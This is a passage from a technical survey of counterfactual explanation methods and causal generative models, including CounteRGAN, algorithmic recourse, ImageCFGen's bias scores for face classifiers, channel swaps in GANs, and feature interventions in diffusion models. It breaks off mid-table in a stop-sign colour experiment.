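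CounteRGAN is fast because it needs only one pass through a trained network. The abstract of the conference version, *CounteRGAN* (2022), gives a speed-up of 2 to 7 orders of magnitude. The upper figure appears to rest on a unit error in the 2021 paper, whose table lists over 302 million seconds, or nearly ten years, for the slowest search on all 10,000 digits. At 30.2 seconds per image, the search would take three and a half days, about 7,000 times as long as CounteRGAN's 45 seconds. These times exclude CounteRGAN's training.

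### When a constraint improves realism

Nemirovsky and colleagues repeated the comparison on two tabular datasets. One contains records of patients tested for diabetes. The other, COMPAS, covers 7,214 arrests in Broward County, Florida, and the classifier predicts whether each person will avoid reoffending for two years.

| Reconstruction error | Real data | Ordinary GAN | CounteRGAN | Random noise |
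|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3.89 | 4.50 | 3.95 | 11.99 |
| Diabetes | 1.84 | 3.33 | 1.79 | 2.44 |
| COMPAS | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 5.43 |

On COMPAS, the ordinary GAN's records count as more realistic because their autoencoder reconstruction error is lower than CounteRGAN's (0.57 against 0.85). But autoencoders tend to reconstruct typical records best, and the ordinary GAN changed people's records almost nine times as much as CounteRGAN did, so it may have replaced many of them with typical records that resemble one another. On all three datasets, CounteRGAN's error is the closest to that of real data.

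The COMPAS result is the weakest of the three because CounteRGAN raised the classifier's score by only 0.07 on average, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary GAN, and a method that changes little will produce realistic results. On the digits and the diabetes records, CounteRGAN raised the score more than the ordinary GAN did and its results were also more realistic, so constraining a generator need not reduce realism.

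CGN's constraints probably did make its images less realistic. A likely reason is that CGN has to assemble each picture from a mask, a texture and a background, which leaves no natural place for shadows or reflections. CounteRGAN's formula, x + G(x), starts from a real image and doesn't rule out any result.

### Six years older, with two fewer offences

One of the COMPAS records describes a 24-year-old man with three prior offences. The classifier put his chance of not reoffending at 0.36. CounteRGAN, with access to the gradients, made him six years older and removed two of the offences, which raised the figure to 0.71.

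A 30-year-old with one prior offence is perfectly realistic, and a discriminator has no reason to object. The change is another matter. If this man waits six years, he will still have at least three prior offences, unless a court wipes his record. If he had been born six years earlier, he would have had more time to collect them. A causal model with an arrow from age to prior offences could represent this, but CounteRGAN treats age and offences as numbers that it can move separately. (The other methods did worse in this respect. Gradient search removed nine offences and the ordinary GAN four, leaving him with −6 and −1.)

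The edit still correctly shows that the classifier gives the altered record 0.71, but not how much of the rise came from age. An auditor could find out by running the classifier on a 30-year-old with three offences.

Nemirovsky and colleagues meant this example to expose bias, not to advise defendants. In the version with hidden gradients, the edit also changed the man's race to "Caucasian", which they took as a sign that the classifier is probably unfair. That doesn't follow, because this version imitates people the classifier scores highly. If they are more often white, it will tend to make people white even if the classifier doesn't use race. The same edit made him 12 years older and changed his charge from possessing cannabis with intent to sell or deliver it to possessing cocaine. Changing only his race and rerunning the classifier would be a much better test.

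### What flips a verdict and what follows from a change

*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of "counterfactual" by which half of an if-then statement the researcher starts with. In causal inference, the researcher chooses the "if" and estimates the "then". In explainable AI, the researcher fixes the desired "then", such as an approved loan, and searches for an "if" that produces it.

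Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which the two lead to different advice. A bank grants a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000.

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, short of the required 225,000. If only one number changes, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people save 30 per cent of their salary, so that savings = 0.3 × salary + U, where U is the applicant's noise term. Abduction gives U = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. Raising the salary to $85,000 then raises savings to 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the total to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The applicant therefore needs a raise of $10,000, rather than the $25,000 needed when savings stay fixed.

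The direct edit can also be too small to produce the desired prediction. If a farmer moves a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield there, the temperature also falls, and the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues proved that a direct edit generally matches the causal counterfactual only if the edited features have no effects on other features.

The same problem arises with faces. Suppose CounteRGAN is explaining a classifier that detects people who are no longer young, and that the classifier agrees with the CelebA labels. Men make up 42 per cent of all faces but 68 per cent of the older ones. To reach the distribution in the convergence theorem, the generator would have to turn nearly half of the women into men. The penalty on large changes discourages this, but the method cannot represent the fact that ageing does not change a person's sex. A causal graph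 can, which is why systems such as ImageCFGen use one to test classifiers.

### Ruling out impossible changes

For the diabetes records, Nemirovsky and colleagues listed features that a patient can't change, such as age, and cancelled any edits to them after the search. Freezing features avoids some absurd advice, but cancelling part of an edit may also undo the change in the classifier's prediction. Freezing also doesn't help with features that can change only together. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), more than a third of the edits that altered a person's education were impossible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age.

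Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) point out in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* that more realistic data can't solve this. Plenty of people have a master's degree at any given adult age, so the edited record looks normal. For a feature with known causes, Mahajan et al. propose measuring the distance from its new value to the value predicted from its causes' new values, instead of to its old value. This keeps features consistent with one another, but the prediction is an average that ignores the individual's noise. If U averages zero in the loan example, the method would pull the savings towards $25,500 and lose the applicant's extra $2,500.

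*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) adds rules written by experts, such as "age cannot fall", and a causal graph estimated from the data. A penalty based on the graph favours covariance between features joined by an arrow and discourages it between all others. This is a crude use of a causal graph, because covariance has no direction and two effects of the same cause will vary together without any arrow between them.

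### Larger images

Nemirovsky and colleagues write that their method would work on CelebA or ImageNet with larger networks, but they left this for future work. *TriShGAN* (2025) describes follow-up work on CounteRGAN that deals with time series (measurements recorded over time) rather than large images, and reports that CounteRGAN tends to change too many values at once. Zhao's similar generator worked on digits, letters and Chinese characters but did worse at distinguishing bird species.

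*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues, 2021) describes the most similar method for larger images. It adapts BigGAN to edit CelebA faces of 128 × 128 pixels so that a classifier changes its prediction of whether the person is young or smiling. The generator outputs the whole edited face, but a penalty keeps it close to the original, and a second loss trains the generator to reverse its own edits. The FID was 5.76, compared with 96.56 for a rival editor and 4.54 for an ordinary BigGAN that generates faces from noise. This is good evidence that such an editor can produce realistic faces. It has an advantage over BigGAN, though, because it starts from real photographs and would get an excellent FID by leaving them unchanged. The discriminator also sees the target class, so training pushes this generator, too, to change a person's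 sex along with their age.

A GAN did much worse on medical images. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that such methods explain one black box with another, so a user can't tell whether an edit reflects the classifier or the generator. They tested the system from *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) on brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. It changed the classifier's decision on most of the brain scans, but the edited scans closely resembled one another. Pixel by pixel, each differed more from its original than 99 per cent of the pairs of scans in the dataset differed from each other.

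Kelly and colleagues' alternative doesn't use a generator. For a given healthy scan, it finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased, identifies the pixels that are enough to produce that label, and moves a patch of the healthy scan towards their values until its label changes. The better version of the method succeeded on 85 per cent of the brain scans with fairly small changes. The patches don't have to look like real disease, because Kelly and colleagues want to audit the classifier, not simulate an illness.

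The brain scans came from only 110 patients, and Kelly and colleagues trained the GAN with its default settings, so a more carefully trained one might do better. But their GAN failed in the same way as the ordinary GAN on MNIST, which also changed the classifier's predictions by producing nearly the same image each time. Counting the changed predictions would not have revealed the problem in either case.

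## ImageCFGen and testing a classifier with causally consistent edits

With ImageCFGen, the user chooses an edit, such as paler skin, and observes whether the classifier's output changes. CounteRGAN works in the opposite direction, searching for an edit that produces the output the user wants. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, designed ImageCFGen to test existing classifiers for bias, whereas CGN's images were used to train new classifier heads. The test needs two pictures of the same person that differ only in the chosen attribute and its effects. CausalGAN can't provide them for a given photograph because it has no encoder, so ImageCFGen adds one.

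### Editing a given face

ImageCFGen consists of an encoder E, a generator G and a causal model of the attributes. It edits an image x with attributes a in Pearl's three steps:

1. Abduction: the encoder computes a code z = E(x, a), which should hold everything in the picture that the attributes leave out. The causal model recovers the noise behind each attribute.
2. Action: the program sets the chosen attributes to their new values and deletes the arrows that point to them.
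3. Prediction: the program recomputes everything downstream of the change, one level of the graph at a time. This gives a full set of new attributes a_c, from which the generator draws x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c).

Sampling from an intervention would draw a new z, and so a different person, each time, and the classifier's outputs would vary for many reasons besides skin tone. (*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) describes another way to get matched pictures, which is to make whole sets of synthetic faces that differ only in chosen attributes.)

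The encoder and generator train together with a discriminator, which receives an image, a code and the attributes. Half the time, the image is a photograph and the code comes from the encoder, and the other half, the code is random and the image comes from the generator. To make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable, the encoder and generator have to become approximate inverses of each other. Dash and colleagues based the generator on StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces. They then froze the generator and trained the encoder further to reduce reconstruction errors.

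The user supplies the causal graph, and the program estimates the equations from the data. Dash and colleagues prove that x_c is a valid counterfactual if the encoder, generator and attribute equations all match the true ones. They also have to assume that the graph and the data determine those equations. This isn't true in general, as the two models of glasses and squinting showed, and they acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification.

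### The bias score

Because the encoder is imperfect, comparing x_c with the original photograph would mix the effect of the edit with the encoder's mistakes. Dash and colleagues therefore compare it with the reconstruction x_r = G(E(x, a), a), which uses the same code. Write N₊ for the number of faces whose label goes from negative for x_r to positive for x_c, N₋ for the number that go the other way, and N for all the faces tested. Then

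bias = (N₊ − N₋) / N.

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is also equal to the change in the share of images with a positive label.

An edit that gave people black hair and pale skin changed the output of a classifier that predicts CelebA's "attractive" label. The predicted label changed for 18.0 per cent of the faces, and 93.7 per cent of those changes were from "not attractive" to "attractive". Out of 1,000 faces, about 169 change to "attractive" and 11 change to "not attractive", so the bias is (169 − 11)/1,000 = 0.158.

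Changes in opposite directions cancel in the bias score, which is a serious weakness. When Dash and colleagues brightened the images, 19.2 per cent of the labels changed, but the bias was −0.001. Dash and colleagues state that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair, but counterfactual fairness requires the output to stay the same for each person, and this score only compares totals. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, avoid the problem by counting every label that changes in either direction.

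### Letting downstream attributes follow

The score also depends on which other attributes the edit can change. Suppose a classifier calls every face attractive unless it has grey hair, and ageing would turn 30 out of 100 dark-haired people grey. If the edit ages their skin but leaves their hair alone, the bias is 0. If the hair changes as well, the bias is −0.30. Both figures are correct, because the classifier ignores wrinkles but penalises the grey hair that ageing causes.

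Dash and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind, with arrows from "young" to grey hair, eyeglasses and a receding hairline. Making young people old gave a bias of −0.136, and making old people young gave +0.087. They didn't report the same test with the hair and glasses held fixed, so we can't tell how much of the effect came through those attributes.

The main experiment on faces with ImageCFGen uses a causal graph with no arrows between attributes. Hair colour and skin tone affect no other attribute in this graph, so ImageCFGen makes the same edit as an ordinary attribute editor with an encoder would. The graph contributes only the assumption that these attributes don't affect one another.

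Changing several attributes together can also make the images worse. Parafita and Vitrià found that image quality in Fader Networks and AttGAN fell as they edited more factors at once. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of edit in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. In their causal graph, fluid around the lungs affects the X-ray view, because very ill patients often have to be X-rayed lying down. Edits to the fluid succeeded equally often whether the view stayed fixed or followed the graph. But when the view changed too, the images were less realistic, and reversing the edit restored the original less accurately.

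### Testing the edits on digits

Morpho-MNIST is a version of the MNIST digits with a known causal graph, in which thicker strokes are also brighter. Dash and colleagues could measure both properties from the pixels with a formula, so they could check how closely each edit matched its target. ImageCFGen's median error was 0.41 for thickness and 10.7 for brightness, compared with 0.25 and 12.5 for the VAE-based system from *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, so neither was better on both. When Dash and colleagues changed which digit the image showed, a separate classifier recognised the requested digit 97.3 per cent of the time. That classifier was only 98.3 per cent accurate on ordinary digits, so 97.3 per cent is about as high as this check could show.

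### Pale skin and the "attractive" label

Faces are harder, and no formula can measure their attributes. ImageCFGen's improvements over the basic design cut the FID on CelebA from 67.1 to 21.3, although its reconstructions still differed visibly from the photographs. Dash and colleagues sampled 10,000 test images and left out those that already had the attribute in question. They didn't edit "male", because they thought any causal graph for it would depend on social conventions. For comparison, they mirrored and brightened the images.

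| Edit | Labels changed | Share of changes towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair, pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair, pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair, pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
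| Fringe | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |

Dash and colleagues treat anything below 0.05 as insignificant. By that standard, pale skin matters with every hair colour and no hair colour matters by itself, although the paper's abstract describes the classifier as biased with respect to both. They also write that most changes for blond hair with pale skin were towards "not attractive", which contradicts the table and would make the bias negative. Separately, they ranked attributes by the average change in the classifier's output when each was switched on. Pale skin raised the output most and baldness lowered it most.

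Mirroring a face, one of the two control edits, shouldn't affect its attractiveness, yet it changed 7.3 per cent of the labels. The roughly 10 per cent that changed with hair colour may therefore be mostly due to instability in the classifier. The other control, brightening the whole image, had no net effect, which suggests that the result for pale skin isn't just a response to lighter pixels.

To check the edited faces, Dash and colleagues showed 66 people ten pairs of images, each with a reconstruction and a counterfactual, and asked which one was edited. People averaged 5.15 correct out of 10, and guessing would give 5, so the edits left no obvious traces. But the researchers didn't ask whether anything besides the skin had changed. If the generator had also added make-up or made the face look younger, the result could have been the same.

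### Training the bias away

Dash and colleagues then trained the classifier further with the loss

classification error + λ · (s(x_r) − s(x_c))²,

where s is the classifier's raw score before it becomes a probability, and λ was 1. The extra term penalises the classifier for scoring a face and its counterfactual differently. The bias for pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032 with black hair and from 0.154 to 0.012 with brown hair. With blond hair it went from 0.077 to −0.041. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 82.6 to 82.3 per cent.

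This is a good result on ImageCFGen's own images, but the same generator made the edits for both training and testing. The classifier may have learned to ignore whatever ImageCFGen does to a face when it makes the skin pale, and may not ignore pale skin in photographs. Edits from a second generator, or matched photographs, would give a better test.

Even a classifier that passes such a test may treat groups differently. Jung and colleagues applied a similar penalty to a blond-hair classifier, using counterfactuals that changed a person's apparent sex. The share of labels that changed with the edit fell from 10.3 to 2.5 per cent. But among people with the same true hair colour, the largest gap between men and women in how often the classifier gave a particular label grew from 47 to 51 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to features such as hair length, which go along with sex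 but are not caused by the features the edit changes, such as the jaw and facial hair. The edit leaves hair length alone, so a classifier can rely on it and still pass the test.

### Three other designs

Parafita and Vitrià, whose 3D scenes were discussed with CausalGAN, deliberately left out the abduction step. Suppose 10 per cent of young people and 50 per cent of older people have grey hair, and a program decides each case by drawing a random number e between 0 and 1. It could make young people grey when e is below 0.1 and older people grey when e is below 0.5. Everyone who is grey when young then stays grey. It could also make older people grey when e is above 0.5, in which case everyone who is grey when young loses the grey with age. Both rules fit the data. Parafita and Vitrià considered any such choice arbitrary, so they drew new noise. ImageCFGen faces the same choice with its yes-or-no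 attributes, because the data only give the percentages.

They also added a decoy by discarding scenes that were too bright or too dark, which made the wall colour correlate with the class although neither affected the other. Changing the wall colour didn't correct the classifier's error in the scene they examined. A faulty generator couldn't have caused this result, because every scene came from the dataset.

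ImageCFGen's scores work only for yes-or-no attributes and classifiers with two classes. *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference* (Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) extended the approach to ten digits and continuous attributes. For a given set of attributes, the method generates four images from random noise and averages the classifier's outputs. It then computes Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the attributes by averaging what each one adds in different combinations. Slant and thickness influenced the digit classifier most, and brightness less. This ranking doesn't use abduction, so it describes digits in general rather than a particular image.

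In a separate test, Taylor-Melanson and colleagues did edit particular digits and looked at which pixels the classifier needed to classify them correctly. It needed fewer pixels for thicker digits, but also for brighter ones. Since thickness causes brightness in this dataset, they suspect that the apparent effect of thickness was really due to brightness.

O’Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, do without labels or a graph of attributes. They train a VAE whose code has two parts, α and β, to maximise

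I(α; Y) + λ · D.

I(α; Y) is the mutual information between α and the classifier's output Y, or how much knowing one tells you about the other. D measures how well the generated images match the data. Training therefore puts what the classifier responds to in α and the rest in β. For a classifier that separates 3s from 8s, changing α opened or closed the digit's loops, while changing β altered its slant and thickness but not the predicted class. On pictures of clothes, randomising one of the α factors reduced the classifier's accuracy, while randomising a β factor hardly affected it.

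Mutual information usually measures only correlation, but here it measures a causal effect because the model makes all the factors independent, so nothing else can explain a link between α and Y. However, the factors are unlabeled, so a person has to look at the images and decide what α means. If several features change together, the method doesn't show which of them the classifier uses.

### Sixteen versions of each patient

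*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to classifiers that look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. For each patient, a causal generator produces 16 versions of the X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. The mean of the classifier's 16 outputs is a prediction with the influence of age and sex averaged out. The "flip rate" is how often the classifier labels one of these versions differently from the original X-ray.

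Their formula keeps the other attributes, including lung size, at the recorded values. The edits therefore leave out any effect that age or sex has through lung size.

To test whether the scores detect bias, Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately biased some classifiers. One method adds a fixed amount to the classifier's raw score for every female patient. Adding 1, for example, raises a probability of 0.45 to 0.69. With added amounts of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, the classifier's ordinary error barely changed until the amount reached 2 (0.444, 0.445, 0.443 and 0.502), while the error of the averaged prediction rose at every step (0.501, 0.612, 0.629 and 0.677). This is an easy case, though, because the added amount depends on the recorded sex and not on anything in the picture.

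Other classifiers learned their bias from skewed training data, which is more realistic. In a test on X-rays from a different collection, the flip rate was 15.8 per cent for the most sex-biased of these and 17.4 per cent for the most age-biased. But it was already 14.3 per cent for the classifier with no added bias. That classifier may have picked up some bias from the ordinary training data, or the generator may have changed more than age and sex. Flips caused by reconstruction errors also count here, because Ibrahim and colleagues compare the edited versions with the original X-ray, whereas ImageCFGen compares them with a reconstruction. A flip rate of 15 per cent is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the rate for an unbiased classifier is known.

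Counterfactuals reduce random error. If a group makes up 1 per cent of 10,000 patients, an ordinary average for that group uses 100 X-rays, while a counterfactual average can use all 10,000. But averaging over more patients does not remove a mistake that the generator makes every time, so Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using their scores alongside separate checks of the generator.

### When the generator changes something else

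Dash and colleagues caution that ImageCFGen needs an accurate causal graph and that its generator may fail in unknown ways. They call it an early prototype that is "not suitable for deployment". The risk of unknown generator failures affects every test in this section that uses generated images, because a changed output shows only that the classifier responded to some difference between two pictures.

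Suppose a classifier responds only to make-up. Image-editing software alters photos of 100 women to make them look male, and in 60 of the photos it also removes the make-up. The classifier's output changes for those 60 photos, so a tester would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on sex.

Something similar happened when Jung and colleagues edited faces with InstructPix2Pix, a program that follows written instructions. The program tended to remove make-up when it changed feminine features. Five people reviewed each edited face, and only 230 of 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of 632 pairs from another collection passed. The accepted pairs may still differ in make-up, because the guidelines allowed it. Dash and colleagues describe no such screening of their 10,000 images.

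Other image-editing methods make similar mistakes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows that a rival method makes women look older by putting dark patches on their chins, because beards and age are correlated among the men in the data. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports that edits to a smile or hair often alter clothing or the background too. In chest X-rays, *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) found that a common editing method also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex when used to change a medical finding.

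These errors are most misleading when the classifier and the generator were trained on the same photographs, as they were in the ImageCFGen experiments. Both may have learned the same accidental correlation, in which case the classifier responds to the feature that the generator added by mistake.

A faulty edit can also hide a real bias. If the requested change doesn't appear in the image, the classifier's output stays the same and the classifier seems fair. When Xing and colleagues edited X-rays to add or remove medical devices, a separate network detected the intended change in only 73 per cent of cases.

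Xing and colleagues also tried changing only the view of the X-ray. Afterwards, a checking network's output matched the original label for fluid in only 73 per cent of cases. The generator may have altered the fluid, or the checking network may rely on the view, which is the fault that such tests are meant to find.

Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers on data with an increasingly strong false link between view and fluid. Changing the view altered 11 per cent of the predictions when there was no link and 47 per cent when it was strongest. Generator errors could account for much of the 11 per cent, but they can't easily explain the increase, because the generator was the same throughout.

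The patch method of Kelly and colleagues avoids the problem because it needs no generator, but it can't make a patient look older, for example. With a generator, an auditor can at least test the suspected side effect separately. If removing a woman's make-up changes the prediction as often as making her look male does, the classifier may not be using her sex at all.

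## Intervening inside generators that were not built causally

ImageCFGen uses a generator to study a classifier. The most direct way to study a generator itself is to keep its trained weights fixed, change some of the values it computes while producing an image, and look at the result. The network's wiring serves as the causal graph, and images it generated need no abduction. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) developed a method of this kind that also searches for the parts worth changing.

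### What counts as a module

Each layer of a typical image generator consists of channels, which are small grids of numbers that later layers turn into pixels. Besserve and colleagues call a group of channels a module if every combination of values the group can take can occur with every combination the other channels can take. Mathematically, the layer's possible states are the Cartesian product of the group's possible states and those of the other channels.

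Suppose one channel in a layer controls hair and another controls the background, and each is either 0 or 1. If the generator can produce all four combinations, each channel is a module, even if (0, 0) and (1, 1) make up 98 per cent of the images. If it can produce only those two, neither channel is a module, because changing one alone puts the layer in a state that the generator never produces. Modules can therefore be correlated, as hair colour and skin colour are, whereas many earlier methods looked for statistically independent factors.

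Besserve and colleagues prove that changing a module always gives an image the generator could have produced, as long as the new values stay within the module's range. They also prove that a group of channels is a module if it shares no noise inputs with the other channels. Ordinary generators don't meet that condition, because they compute every channel from the same noise vector.

The strict definition probably also fails in practice. The VAE that Besserve and colleagues trained on faces takes 128 noise values. If a group of channels and the remaining channels each contain enough information to recover all 128, the layer's real states form a 128-dimensional set, while freely combining the states of the two groups would form a 256-dimensional one. The modules they report are best understood as approximations, and the evidence for them is how the altered images look.

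### Swapping channels between two images

The method makes a "hybrid" of two generated images:

1. Draw two noise vectors, z₁ and z₂, generate both images, and record the channel values at one layer.
2. Take the values of the chosen channels from the second image and all the others from the first.
3. Feed this mixture to the remaining layers, which draw the hybrid.

The hybrid is a strict counterfactual about the network. It shows what the first image would have been if these channels had taken their values from the second.

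To find out which channels belong together, Besserve and colleagues swap one channel c at a time and compute an influence map,

IM(c) = E|Y(z₁, with c from z₂) − Y(z₁)|,

where Y is the image and the average E runs over many random pairs. The map shows how much each pixel changes. They smooth the maps, mark the quarter of the pixels that change most, and stack the results into a table S with one row per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates S as a product WH with no negative entries. The rows of H are a few template maps, W records how much each channel resembles each template, and every channel joins the group of its strongest template.

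They prove that this recovers the true groups in a toy network where each group affects at least one pixel that no other group touches. Real faces may not meet this condition. An influence map records only where the image changes, so the method can't separate two factors that alter the same pixels, such as age and skin tone.

### Faces, birds and teddy bears

On a VAE trained on CelebA, the procedure found three groups of channels, for the background, the face and the hair. When the researchers clustered two overlapping subsets of the channels, more than 90 per cent of the shared channels fell in the same group both times. Agreement was considerably lower with four groups. Stable groups are not necessarily meaningful, however, since three groups also worked best for a DCGAN, but one of them combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head.

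In BEGAN, a more advanced face generator, swaps had to be made in two successive layers to have a noticeable effect. One group transferred the hair. The other two divided the face less obviously: one transferred the eye contours, mouth and nose, and the other the eyelids and face shape. By FID, the hybrids were 2 to 16 per cent further from real photographs than BEGAN's ordinary images. That is a small loss of realism, but FID doesn't measure whether the right feature moved, and the researchers did not count successful transfers.

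They also swapped channels between classes in BigGAN. Some hybrids of a cock and an ostrich kept almost the same bird against a new background. Mixing a koala with a teddy bear gave a teddy bear in a tree and a "teddy-koala" with a toy's texture and a koala's colour. BigGAN probably couldn't produce these pictures from any single label and noise vector. If so, the swaps can make new combinations because they fail the paper's own test of a module.

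Besserve and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers on three koala–teddy hybrids. ResNet labelled all three "koala", NASNet labelled two "teddy", and the other two classifiers each labelled one "teddy". The researchers consider NASNet the most robust because they see the hybrids as teddy bears in a koala's surroundings. But three images are very few, and the swap may have transferred some of the koala along with its tree. CGN's recombined images are more useful here because each has separate labels for shape, texture and background.

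### Opening a generator or replacing it

CGN is in effect a surrogate for BigGAN, replacing the original generator with one that makes similar but probably less realistic pictures. Besserve and colleagues leave BigGAN's ordinary images exactly as they were, so their findings apply to BigGAN itself. However, CGN's parts have names from the start, and wherever its mask equals 1, changing the background leaves the object's pixels unchanged. A channel swap has no such guarantee, and somebody has to look at the hybrids and decide what each module means.

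In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) automatically matched a generator's channels to objects using a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image as tree, sofa and so on. They then forced sets of channels off or on. In a generator of conference rooms, turning off the 20 of 512 channels matched to people, curtains or windows removed most of them, but doing the same for tables and chairs only shrank them. In church scenes, forcing on the channels for doors added doors to buildings but never to the sky, so later layers must have suppressed the doors there.

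Many channels still have no clear name. When people described the 512 channels of one layer in a living-room generator, at least half the people agreed on a word for only 201 channels. But intervening on a channel can be useful even if it has no name. Bau and colleagues found 20 channels that were active where images had visible flaws. Turning them off improved the FID of the affected images from 43.16 to 27.14, while turning off 20 random channels had no effect.

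A more recent approach describes activations in words. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) presents a system that uses activations from partway through generation to answer questions about the final image, before the answers are visible in the unfinished picture. This shows what information the activations contain, but testing whether the generator uses that information requires an intervention.

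### States the network never reaches

A successful swap may not show how the generator normally works, because the swap can create a state that the generator never produces naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain this problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two numbers, and its natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from the natural state (1, 0) and the second from the natural state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. They prove that enough swaps will produce a state outside the natural set for almost any set except a box aligned with the axes. Such a box is a Cartesian product, which is the condition Besserve and colleagues include in their definition of a module.

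An intervention that puts the network in a state natural inputs don't produce is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate a part of the network that is otherwise inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small classifier in which an intervention changes the output from B to A, as intended, but only by activating a unit that no natural example of A activates, so the explanation drawn from that output is wrong.

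Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted silent pathways of this kind in language models, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them. Measuring how far an intervention had moved the activations from their usual values did not reliably identify the misleading cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity in individual units. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did. The problem can be rare or common depending on the model and method, and we can't infer from these figures how common it is in image generators.

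### Swaps in diffusion models

Most current text-to-image systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over several steps, guided by a prompt. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) studied the channels with the largest average values in five such models. Setting these channels to zero ruined the images, while zeroing the same number of channels with small values had little effect. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because zeroing a large value is a much bigger change than zeroing a small one.

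In their more revealing swap experiments, the researchers generated a source and a target image from the same noise but different prompts, then copied up to 1,024 large channels from the source into the target. On the model FLUX.1[schnell], the result scored 96 out of 100 for similarity to the source and 3 for similarity to the target. These channels carry nearly the whole picture, so they are not a module for any particular factor. When the researchers used a mask to copy the channels only within the region of the main object, the result was a real mixture, with scores of 42 and 48, so the separation came from the mask. Averaging the two unfinished images at each step did almost as well on this model (40 and 47), but on the other four models it produced little more than the source.

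Intervening on smaller parts of a generator may separate concepts better. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) identifies the 5 per cent of internal positions that respond most to a concept, and reports that erasing the concept depends on choosing those positions instead of random ones. The positions for two concepts overlapped by less than 5 per cent.

### Why a white stop sign comes out red

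In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced how one internal feature influences another in FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image in four steps. Its early blocks process text and image in two separate streams that exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained "transcoders", wide networks that imitate the small networks inside each block while keeping only a few features active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "red region" or "cat".

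For a given prompt and step, they held the attention pattern and the set of active features fixed. The input to any later feature is then a plain sum, apart from a constant:

input = Σ (activation of earlier feature × its weight on the later one) + contributions from the prompt, the noise and the transcoders' errors.

The researchers drew the largest terms as arrows to make a causal graph of part of the computation. They then tested the arrows by multiplying a feature's activation by a chosen number and generating the image again.

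The text stream accounted for 89.9 per cent of the influence on image features at the first step, but only 5.4 per cent by the fourth. This fits earlier observations, reviewed in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), that the coarse structure of an image appears early. Interventions confirmed this pattern. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of images, but suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it.

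Some features affect how an object looks even though they don't respond to its name. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", suppressing features that respond to words such as "batter" and "glove" usually left a plain wooden stick. In 87.5 per cent of images, the object kept its shape but was no longer recognisable as a baseball bat. Suppressing the features for the bat itself replaced or removed it in 45.8 per cent of images, compared with 6.3 per cent when the related features were suppressed.

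Another feature responds to the word "dog" and inhibits cat features. Inverting this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 attempts, and suppressing the dog features alone did so once. Doing both at lower strengths worked in 36.1 per cent of cases.

The most useful experiment concerns objects with a typical colour. Asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. The graph shows features for "stop sign" pushing the red feature up and features for "white" pushing it down, with "stop sign" usually winning. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three others, and compared ways of choosing those three on 240 images each:

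| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
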